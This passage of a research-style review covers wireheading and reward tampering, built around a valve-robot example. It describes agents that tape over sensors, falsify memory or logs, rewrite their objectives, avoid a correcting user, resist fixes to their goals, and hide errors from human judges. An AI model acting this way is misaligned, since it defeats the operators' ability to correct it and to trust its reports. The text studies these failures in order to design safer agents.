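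The designer wanted the water off, but it may still be running. Once the box is running, the reward-seeker observes a reward of 1 whatever its true reward is, so it has no preference about the valve. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the action that comes first alphabetically. If the robot's options are "close" and "open", it will close the valve, but it would leave the water running if the designer had named the first option "shut".

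Ring and Orseau give two descriptions of this outcome that are hard to reconcile. They write that, from its own perspective, an agent that takes such a shortcut "is just doing its job". But they also praise the knowledge-seeker because it "will not deceive itself", which implies that the others do. Their equations support the first description. The reward-seeker's utility is the reward it receives, not the reward the inner environment sent, so tampering does not make it fail at its objective. Tampering does defeat the purpose of the designer, who hoped the two rewards would stay the same.

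### Whether the agents are deluded

Despite the name of the box, the reward-seeker need not be deluded, because it can program the box to change only the reward and leave the rest of its observation alone. The robot then sees that the valve is open, receives a reward of 1, and knows that it set the reward itself. In one version of the model, the rest of the observation includes the reward that the inner environment sent. The robot belongs in the bottom right cell of the original table of four cases, because the valve is open and the robot believes it is open.

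An agent like this has no reason to corrupt anything but its reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, contrast it with an agent whose reward is a function of its observations, which has a reason to corrupt those too. They extended the AIXIjs software to simulate both. In one simulation, a tile makes the agent see gold all around it wherever it goes, and the agent heads for that tile. Some agents missed such opportunities because they had too little computing power, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took them.

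An agent that corrupts its observations may lose information it needs to decide what to do. Everitt and colleagues point out that this partly discourages tampering when the agent and its reward function rely on the same observations. If they rely on different ones, the agent can falsify what the reward function receives and still observe the world accurately itself. Accurate beliefs therefore do not protect against wireheading, and being able to keep them can make wireheading more attractive.

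The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't separate the two so easily. They have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users than the reward-seeker is.

But a robot can lose the ability to check the valve without coming to believe falsely that it is closed. Suppose the robot thinks the probability that the valve is closed is 0.1 when it programs the box to output "closed". Like the robot that taped over its sensor, it can disregard the report and keep its probability at 0.1. It can still update on other information. If it knows that a technician finds and closes one in ten open valves every hour, it should raise its probability to 0.19 after an hour.

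For the reports to mislead it, the robot would have to forget what it had done. Models based on AIXI normally give the agent a perfect memory of its history. The same two researchers dropped this assumption in a later paper, Orseau and Ring (2012), *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, on the grounds that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. Suppose the robot loses all record of programming the box and goes back to assuming that the sensor reports one open valve in five as "closed". If it treats the reports as independent, three of them in a row will raise its probability that the valve is closed from 0.1 to 0.93:

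0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.93

This robot is in false success with respect to the valve. But none of the agents that use the box has a motive to erase its memory this way. The goal-seeker's utility depends on the reports it receives, not on its beliefs about the valve, so it gains nothing by believing the reports.

### When the environment can change the agent

The agents discussed so far risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can damage them. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code is part of the environment, so the environment can read and rewrite it. They compare these with a "survival agent", whose only objective is to keep its original code.

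In a simplified case, the environment can turn the reward-seeker into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. While its code is intact, the reward-seeker can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. It gets the maximum reward if and only if its code survives, so the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like the best survival agent. It has a strong reason to keep its beliefs about the world accurate, because it needs to notice threats.

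The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict, because they need to observe the world to stay safe but have to block out their observations to get what they want. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeker can learn about dangers only by making observations that it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, but it still has to learn something to achieve its objective.

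### Why knowledge-seeking does not suit ordinary tasks

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It resists the delusion box because it can't use the box to give itself information it doesn't already have. But Hibbard notes that this argument holds only if the agent's programs can't generate all observations with equal probability. Random observations raise this agent's utility even if they contain nothing worth knowing, because they contradict most of the environments that predicted something else.

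AIXIjs includes a simulation of this problem. A tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations, one of which has a utility function of the same form as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, stop exploring and watch the tile indefinitely. A third agent, based on a design from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), ignores the tile. Its utility depends on how much an observation changes the probabilities it assigns to different environments, and the noise doesn't change them. In a maze without the noisy tile, and with a flexible enough model of its surroundings, this agent explored about 99% of the squares it could reach in 200 steps, while the other two averaged 87% and 73%.

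The improved design would presumably have no use for a box full of noise either, but it still can't be given a task. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau presents it as an advantage that such an agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world. An operator who wants the water off would see this as a defect, because a knowledge-seeking robot might close the valve to see what happens but would have no reason to keep it closed once it knew.

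Such an agent might do what the operator wants by coincidence. In one AIXIjs experiment, the reward dispenser gave a reward three times in four, and once the agents had found it, it was the only unpredictable thing in the maze. The two agents designed to seek noise stayed beside it and collected more reward on average than an agent designed to maximise reward. The thesis offers no good explanation for the reward-maximiser's poor result. The noise-seeking agents were not seeking reward, though, and would have had no reason to stay if the dispenser had given a reward every time.

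Hibbard also objects that knowledge-seeking agents can still behave harmfully in other ways, such as by doing damage in pursuit of resources. He would use knowledge-seeking only to motivate an agent while it is still learning about its environment. The agent would then switch to a utility function defined over the model it has learned, which lets a designer specify that a valve be closed, not just reported as closed.

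## Objectives defined over the agent's model of the world

Hibbard explains this proposal using his dogs as an example. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are from his mental model of the world, not from what he can see. A film on television gives him false observations, but he knows it is a film, so it doesn't change what he believes about the dogs. An agent that scored its own model in this way would gain nothing by feeding itself pictures of happy dogs.

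### How the agent computes its score

The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. A model here is a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations. It can make random choices, and it has hidden states that the agent does not observe directly, such as the position of a valve. Given a history h, the agent selects the program q that maximises:

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

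P(h | q) is the probability that the program produces the observations in h in response to the agent's actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor, ρ(q), is the program's initial probability, which halves with every extra bit of length. A program one bit longer than another must therefore give the observations more than twice the probability to replace it.

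Call the selected program q₀. The agent then averages the utility of the program's possible hidden states, z, weighting each by its probability:

u(h) = sum over all z of P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

If the utility is 1 when the valve is closed and 0 when it is open, this reduces to:

u(h) = P(valve closed | h, q₀)

The robot can't raise this score by adopting a more favorable model, because it chooses the model based only on the model's length and fit with the history.

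### Two agents that leave the delusion box alone

Hibbard illustrates the proposal with two simple agents. The first agent's environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise, except that this value is reversed one time in a hundred. The agent observes s and v, guesses r, and gets a utility of 1 for each correct guess. It can also overwrite its observations, which gives it a delusion box.

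An agent that keeps watching s can guess r correctly every time, because r is always the previous value of s. If it overwrites its observations, it can predict s from its model for a while, but it will miss the occasional reversals, and its guesses will gradually get worse until they are no better than chance. The agent therefore does not overwrite its observations.

In the second example, the agent directly observes a single variable and guesses its next value. The variable changes at random once every four steps and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches it is right three times out of four and has an even chance of being right the fourth time, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the delusion box switched on, the average falls to 0.5.

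Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Both examples also involve guessing, so the agents lose utility whenever they stop observing, but a robot that closes a valve may not need to observe much. Hibbard notes that in a world without randomness, an agent that has learned an accurate model has no further use for observations. Such an agent would also have no reason to fool itself.

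### The valve robot's choice

Suppose that the robot has time for only one action before it reads the sensor. "Work" closes the valve with probability 0.8. "Tape" leaves the valve open and makes the sensor read "closed". Without tape, the sensor is always right. The robot knows all this, and the two kinds of objective give its options these expected values:

| Objective | Work | Tape |
|---|---|---|
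| **Observation-based: 1 for a "closed" reading** | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Model-based: the probability that the valve is closed** | 0.8 | 0 |

The robot tapes the sensor under the observation-based objective but does the actual task under the model-based one, because its model includes the fact that tape produces a "closed" reading without closing anything.

Now suppose that someone else may have jammed the sensor so that it always reads "closed". The robot's model gives this a probability of 5%, whatever the state of the valve. If the robot works, it can get a "closed" reading either because the valve is closed, with probability 0.8, or because the valve is open and the sensor is jammed, with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. When it reads "closed", it calculates:

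P(valve closed | "closed") = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01) = 0.8 / 0.81 ≈ 0.99

The robot stops with a score of 0.99, but the valve may be open, in which case a world-based objective would give it 0. According to the robot's model, the valve is open after one "closed" reading in 81. If the sensor is jammed, the valve is open after one in five, because the robot fails to close the valve one time in five.

The model-based objective therefore removes the motive for self-delusion but does not guarantee success. The possible jam gives the robot no new motive to deceive itself. Before it reads the sensor, the robot assigns probability 0.81 to a "closed" reading, which would give it a score of 0.8/0.81. An "open" reading would give it a score of 0, so its expected score from working is still 0.8. In general, an agent that remembers its actions and updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to become more confident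 that the valve is closed just by changing what it will observe.

### Judging the future by the present objective

This protection fails if the robot can falsify its memory. Suppose it can tape the sensor and then replace its record of the taping with a record of having done the work. It will later read "closed" from the sensor, apply its model to the false record, and compute a score of 0.99. If the robot chooses the action that leads to the highest later score, it will prefer this trick to doing the work, which it expects to score 0.8. If it instead scores each action by how likely its present model says the valve is to be closed, the trick scores 0.

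The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes the same choice in general terms. A programmer gives an agent a function that calculates the utility of the world from the agent's current knowledge. The agent can either bring about a fairly good state of the world or make itself falsely believe that the world is in an excellent one. It chooses the false belief if it tries to maximise the result the function will return later, but the fairly good state if it applies the function now to the states it predicts. JGWeissman notes that the programmer, having built the agent to have accurate beliefs, might not have expected the two methods to differ.

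In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed "observation-utility maximisers" as an alternative to reward-seeking agents. An observation-utility maximiser uses its own utility function to score the futures it predicts. *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that the agent gains nothing by interfering with this function, because it evaluates plans with the present function instead of predicting what the function will return in the future.

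This rule does not specify what the agent should score. The goal-seeking agent that uses the delusion box also has a fixed utility function, but that function depends only on observations. A commenter on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* makes a related objection to utility functions over states of the world, arguing that a machine with only sensory data must still somehow tell real utility from apparent utility.

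A designer therefore has to decide what the objective is about and when the agent applies it. Giving the robot a third option, "rewrite", separates the two decisions. This option leaves the valve open and the sensor untouched but changes the robot's objective so that everything scores 1.

| Objective | Applied | Work | Tape | Rewrite | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation-based** | Now | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Tape |
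| **Observation-based** | Later | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Tape or rewrite |
| **Model-based** | Now | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Work |
| **Model-based** | Later | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | Rewrite |

Only a robot that applies a model-based objective now chooses to work. Like a patient of the desire machine, a robot that rewrites its objective need not believe anything false about the valve.

A robot whose objective is to satisfy its operator might likewise find it easier to change the operator than to close the valve. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. The designer could use such a function to have the robot judge next year's results by what the operator values today, which would remove the incentive to make the operator easier to please.

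### Agents that can change themselves

An agent that can rewrite its objective also needs to predict how it will behave afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and the command changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. They compare three types of agent:

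- A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that it will act differently if its objective changes.

The hedonistic chess player submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan is worth more to such an agent than always setting its utility to 1. The ignorant player is indifferent to submitting the command because it expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic player predicts that it would stop trying to win if it submitted the command, so it refuses.

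A numerical example in the comments on Heinisch's post distinguishes the three, although its agent does not choose to be changed. The agent sends A or B twice. Under its original objective, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two choices, a program swaps the values of AA and AB, and the agent knows this in advance.

| Agent | What it plans | Value it expects | What it does | Value by its original objective |
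|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | A, then B | 10 | A, then B | −1 |
| **Ignorant** | A, then A | 10 | A, then B | −1 |
| **Realistic** | B, then B | 1 | B, then B | 1 |

The hedonistic and ignorant agents act identically, but only the ignorant one is mistaken. It expects its first A to lead to AA, and it misjudges the effect of that action because it is wrong about what it will do next. The realistic agent gives up the 10 because it knows it would not send the second A.

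Hibbard had already published a result about self-modification. He showed that an agent that can replace its whole way of choosing actions, including its utility function, will never do so, given three assumptions:

1. The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
2. The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
3. The agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement by its present standards.

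The argument is that at every step the agent already picks the option with the highest value under its present utility function, so no replacement can do strictly better by that function. This result doesn't depend on the objective being model-based. A reward-seeking agent that met the assumptions would also keep its objective, and would then use the delusion box to achieve it.

Everitt and colleagues consider Hibbard's result too weak for safety. It shows that one of the best strategies involves no self-modification, but an ignorant agent has such a strategy too and may still choose an equally good one that damages it. They drop the assumption about strict improvement and prove that a realistic agent, if it knows what each modification would do, will adopt a new way of choosing actions only if it does equally well by the agent's original utility function in the situations the agent actually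 reaches. They point out that this result does not rule out the chess player altering the chessboard program to report wins the player has not earned.

A realistic agent also protects mistakes in its objective. If the designer typed "valve 12" but meant "valve 21", the robot will resist the correction, because a corrected robot would leave valve 12 open. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents. They also list the risk that such agents will stop themselves from exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

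The rule needs care when an agent is still learning what its objective should be. Suppose the operator wants one of two valves closed, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. If it scores every future with these weights, closing one valve is worth 0.5 whether or not it asks the operator first, so it has no reason to ask. Dewey's design for an agent that learns its utility function avoids this by fixing the rule for revising the weights rather than the weights themselves. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent scores each possible history with the weights it would hold after that history. Asking first is then worth 1 if the operator answers truthfully and the robot can close either valve.

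### When the model is wrong

A model-based objective is only as good as the model. In Hibbard's first example, the utility function refers to the variable r in the agent's model, which Hibbard notes is different from the variable r in the environment. If its model were wrong, the agent could give itself a high score while guessing badly.

Using only the most probable model makes this more likely. Suppose the robot treats the possible jam as a choice between two models, one with a working sensor and one with a jammed sensor, instead of as an uncertain state within a single model. The working-sensor model starts with a probability of 0.95, and it is still much more probable than the other after the robot has worked and read "closed". If the robot then discards the other model, it assigns a probability of 1 to a closed valve instead of 0.99. The difference is small, but the robot no longer has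 any reason to check.

Coincidences can also mislead the agent. Hibbard points out that if the rare reversals of s happened to occur when his agent took a particular action, the agent might learn that the action caused them. More training makes this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. No known algorithm reliably finds the most probable program, so a real agent has to use one that is merely good.

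AIXI averages over all its models instead of committing to one, but some of them stop producing predictions partway through a history. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories, so they have to decide how to interpret the missing predictions. These are usually taken to mean that the agent may die at that point. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the designer could instead treat them as ignorance about what follows, with the agent assuming the worst possible continuation.

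Their example shows that the interpretation can change which action is best. At each step, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2, but the model stops half the time when the agent takes the risky action. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later step's weight is half the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if stopping means death and no further reward. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation in this example still gives a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3. The agent should therefore play safe if stopping means death and take the risk if it means ignorance, even though its model and rewards are the same in both cases.

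Wyeth and Hutter also show that some objectives have no best plan. Suppose closing the valve at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never closing it is worth nothing. Closing it at step 10 is worth 0.9 and at step 100 is worth 0.99, so the robot always does better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever, it gets 0. They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to the total. The utility function still takes a history as its input, so the designer still has to work out which histories indicate that the valve is closed.

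### Finding the valve in a model the robot has not yet learned

A designer must write the objective before the agent learns its model. In chess this is easy, because the designer can program a complete model of the game. If nobody knows anything about the environment, a model-based objective is impossible. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. A designer can give the agent a specification, such as a description, a picture or a recording, and the agent later looks for a match in its model. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health.

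The search can fail, or it can find several candidates. Hibbard suggests that an agent that finds no match could keep learning until it finds one. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe one.

A wrong match can be worse than no match, because it can bring back the problem the model was supposed to solve. Hibbard's second agent has to guess "the environment variable that is observed", which he takes to match the variable in the world. If the agent matched it to its own observation instead, it could switch on the delusion box, set each observation to agree with its guess, and score 1 at every step instead of 0.875. A robot that learns the word "closed" from examples in which the sensor was always right likewise has no evidence about whether the word refers to the valve or the reading. It may pursue the wrong one even if its model represents both well.

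Asking people to judge the outcomes does not solve this. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He would much prefer a world without it, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the snapshots, so he would rank the two worlds about equally. The AI would therefore learn only his preferences about things he could see in the snapshots, and would miss how much he cares about the genocide.

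Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables, the hidden variables in people's own models of the world. An operator who looks at a gauge wants the valve behind it to be closed, and the valve's position is a latent variable in the operator's model. The robot's model may represent the same pipe differently. Matching the operator's variable to one in the robot's model is probably easy for a valve, which both models are likely to represent as a separate object. It is harder for something like health, and harder still if the operator's concept depends on a mistaken theory, because an accurate model may then contain nothing that corresponds to that concept.

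### When the model's categories change

Even a correct match may not last, because the agent may replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. In de Blanc's example, an agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything.

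An agent whose objective is defined over its observations avoids this crisis, because its possible observations stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for those changes. He instead looks for a way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

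His method translates between the two models by matching each state in the new one with one or more states in the old one and giving each match a probability. A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. A computer program searches for the translation that comes closest to meeting these conditions.

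De Blanc tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best result from ten runs, the old ends match the new ends, and the middle place of the five matches each of the two old inner places with probability of about one half. The objective carries over as one would hope, with a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

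Other objectives translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the second place in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. An agent standing in the middle would know exactly where it was but would count as only half successful. It would be uncertain about what its old objective meant in the new corridor, and looking around more carefully would not resolve that uncertainty.

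De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the two models are so similar. In a more realistic case, a valve robot might start with a model in which valves are either open or closed, and later learn one that records the flow through each valve in litres per hour. If a worn valve still lets through a tenth of a litre per hour with the handle turned as far as it will go, the old model would class it as closed. Whether the robot has achieved its objective then depends on how much water the designer would have tolerated, which the original objective did not specify.

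## Treating reward as evidence that can be false

A designer can say roughly what a closed valve is, but it is much harder to define a clean house. The designer may instead have the robot learn what people want from the rewards they give it. The rewards are then evidence about the objective, and that evidence can be false.

The racing boat that circles in a lagoon is an extreme case. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the boat's points match its true reward everywhere on the course except in the lagoon, where its true reward is 0 however many points it scores.

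This problem is harder than ordinary noise. If a state occasionally gives a wrong reward, the agent can return many times and compare the results. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) notes that when most of the rewards an agent samples for an action in a given state are uncorrupted, their median recovers the true average. But the reward in the lagoon is too high on every lap, so the median over many laps is also too high.

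### Learning an objective from a distorted score

Everitt and Hutter call their design "value reinforcement learning". It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, which leads to a state s.
2. A "principal", such as the robot's operator, scores that state with a utility function u*, which the agent does not know.
3. The agent's sensors may distort the score, as the self-delusion function dₛ describes for that state.
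4. The agent receives the reward r = dₛ(u*(s)).

The agent assigns a probability to each utility function the principal might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating r as if it were the undistorted score.

Everitt and Hutter show how this goes wrong with a chess example, and the same numbers work for a valve. Suppose the valve starts closed, and the robot thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the operator wants the water off and a 1/3 chance that the operator wants it on. Leaving the valve closed scores 0 either way. Opening it scores −1 if the operator wants the water off and 1 if the operator wants it on, for an expected score of −1/3, so the robot should leave it closed.

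But the robot can also open the valve and rig its sensor to report 1. It predicts that it will then receive a 1, conclude that the operator wanted the water on, and score the open valve as a complete success, with a value of 1. It therefore prefers this plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always values actions exactly as a reward-seeker does, because once it assumes r is accurate, its expected utility equals r.

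The robot knows that the valve is open but is wrong about what the operator wants, so it can be in false success even though it perceives the pipe accurately. The robot that taped over its sensor avoided being misled by allowing for the tape, and a designer could try to make this robot allow for distortions in its reward in the same way. Everitt and Hutter doubt that this is practical, because the designer would have to specify how every state distorts the reward, which is hard if the agent represents states in a form that people cannot read.

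They instead restrict what the agent may do. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward it will receive and the reward the principal would give, according to its present beliefs about u*. It may take an action only if these predictions match in every state the action might lead to. If the robot opens the valve and rigs the sensor, it is certain to receive a 1, but it thinks the principal would give a 1 with probability only 1/3, so the constraint forbids this plan. Opening the valve with a working sensor is allowed, since both predictions then give 1 a probability of 1/3 and −1 a probability of 2/3.

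Among the permitted actions, the value of an action a reduces to:

V(a) = sum over all s and u of P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk is evidence that there is some inside, but deciding to look is not.

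The constraint removes the motive for tampering but does not block every distortion. Suppose the robot thought the two utility functions equally likely, and faulty wiring swapped rewards of 1 and −1. Its two predictions would still match, so it could open the valve, receive a 1 from an operator who meant −1, and learn the opposite of what the operator wants. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes.

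Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a small simulation with 20 states. In some states, the sensor always reported the maximum reward of 3, and a reward-seeking agent always chose one of these. They gave the constrained agent two states with accurate sensors to learn from, and it usually ruled out every state with a distorted reward. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how closely the two predictions must match in practice.

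### What reward alone cannot reveal

Everitt and colleagues' 2017 framework does not assume that the rewards an agent observes are accurate. It consists of states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and a corruption function that turns true reward into observed reward. The agent sees its current state and the observed reward. Its "regret" is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows everything about the environment would.

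Everitt and colleagues first prove that the problem has no good solution without further assumptions. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 whenever a valve is closed and 0 whenever it is open. In one world, these rewards are true. In another, the operator wants the valve open, and the corruption function reverses every reward. The robot receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it keeps the valve closed for a fraction f of the time, its average true reward is f in the first world and 1 − f in the second. The highest possible average is 1 in either world, so the robot loses at least half of the achievable reward in at least one of them.

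The general theorem is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the largest possible regret. Ignoring suspicious rewards does not help. The robot that gets a high reward from standing in the shower could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell which of the two rewards is false.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence can do very badly, because having no motive to falsify the evidence doesn't help if it is already false. In their worst case with ten risky states, at most two of them corrupt, the agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. It cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in the one whose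 observed reward looks best, which may be corrupt.

### Cross-checking and random choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. If the agent can also learn about a state while in a different one, it can compare the reports. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that the reports it receives are corrupted in at most one of them.

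| Robot | Report received in room 1 | Report received in room 2 | Possible true rewards (room 1, room 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learns only about the room it is in** | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| **Learns about both rooms from each** | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

The second robot can be sure of the answer because the two reports agree, and both could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. If the reports had disagreed, it could not have told which room to trust, but a report from a third room would have let it decide by majority vote. In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states.

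The robot in the shower could meet this condition by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in a laboratory, or stories that convey what people value, could realistically meet it too. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that misperceives a person's actions in one state and concludes that the person wants to be there. Cross-checking also depends on the limit q being right. If every source is wrong in the same way, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

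When cross-checking is impossible, the agent can choose at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, which Everitt and colleagues call "quantilising". Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. Their formula sets the threshold at about 0.968. They also assume that good states are plentiful, with at least 32 in this case having a true reward above the threshold. The agent then has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The method is much less useful for a task with only one right outcome. If the valve is closed in one state and falsely reported as closed in one other, the robot picks the wrong state half the time.

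They compared the methods in a small grid with several goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent averaged the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, although its true reward varied widely between runs. Anyone who saw only the observed rewards would have thought the two agents equally successful.

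### Tampering with the reward program or with its inputs

An agent may find reward that is already corrupt, or it may cause the corruption itself. In their later paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to cause it. A diagram contains the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper but cannot prove that the agent has one.

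The valve robot could edit the program that converts sensor readings into reward so that it returns 1 for every reading. It could also leave the program alone and cover the sensor with tape. These two kinds of tampering need different remedies.

Everitt and colleagues compare remedies for tampering with the program in a grid where the agent is supposed to collect diamonds. The program initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the program if the agent visits them, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

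| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| **The reward it will receive** | Changes the program to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| **Reward by the present program, allowing for how a new program would change its behaviour** | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| **Reward by the present program, ignoring how a new program would change its behaviour** | Neither tampers nor avoids the user, and collects diamonds |
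| **What the user wants, with the user's corrections as evidence** | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| **Reward by the program the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe plan** | Works out that this program rewards diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third agents both judge the future by their present objective, as the previous section recommended. The third agent is indifferent to changes in its program. The same indifference was a weakness in the chess player, which might ruin itself by accident, but here it lets the user correct a mistake.

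The fourth agent resembles Everitt and Hutter's agent because it treats what people tell it as evidence. Its designer must specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The fifth agent can learn this relation from experience, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe plan.

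None of these remedies stops the robot from taping over its sensor. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider two proposals described earlier, computing the reward from the agent's whole history or, as Hibbard suggests, from its beliefs about the world. They conclude that an agent with belief-based rewards has no reason to tamper with its own model if three conditions hold. The agent must ignore how a new model would change its later behaviour, its reward program must be fixed, and its model must affect the world only through its actions.

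For the agent to do the task, the reward program must also read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the valve is closed as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for the first model would then reward the retrained model for the opposite behaviour.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. They summarise the agent's history, so they cannot include anything that its history does not reveal. If no observation depends on whether the valve is closed, representing the valve does not help a model predict observations, so training it to predict them does not encourage it to represent the valve. A designer can reduce this problem by rewarding the robot only when its beliefs make it clear that the task is done, which encourages it to check.

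Later researchers have used similar diagrams to study agents that plan less far ahead. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step. Its diagrams show that an ordinary agent may have a reason to control every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained this way has a reason to control only those of the current step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes beyond what such diagrams can show, arguing that tampering is the rational choice for any capable agent that really maximises reward, and that such an agent would also try to stop people from switching it off.

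### A judge who sees only part of what happened

So far, the principal has scored the true state, and any error has come afterwards. But a human principal may not know the true state either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximise that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the case where people see only some observations of what happened and form beliefs about the rest. They judge by those beliefs, so training favours whatever looks best to them.

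Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A valve robot that keeps a log faces the same choice. Suppose an attempt to close the valve works half the time. A closed valve is worth 10, an untouched valve 0, and a failed attempt −5, or −7 if the robot hides the error, since nobody comes to repair the damage. The log reads "closed" after a success. If the log is blank, the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did not try, so the operator values a blank log at 0.2 × −7 = −1.4.

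| Robot's policy | True value | Value as it looks to the operator |
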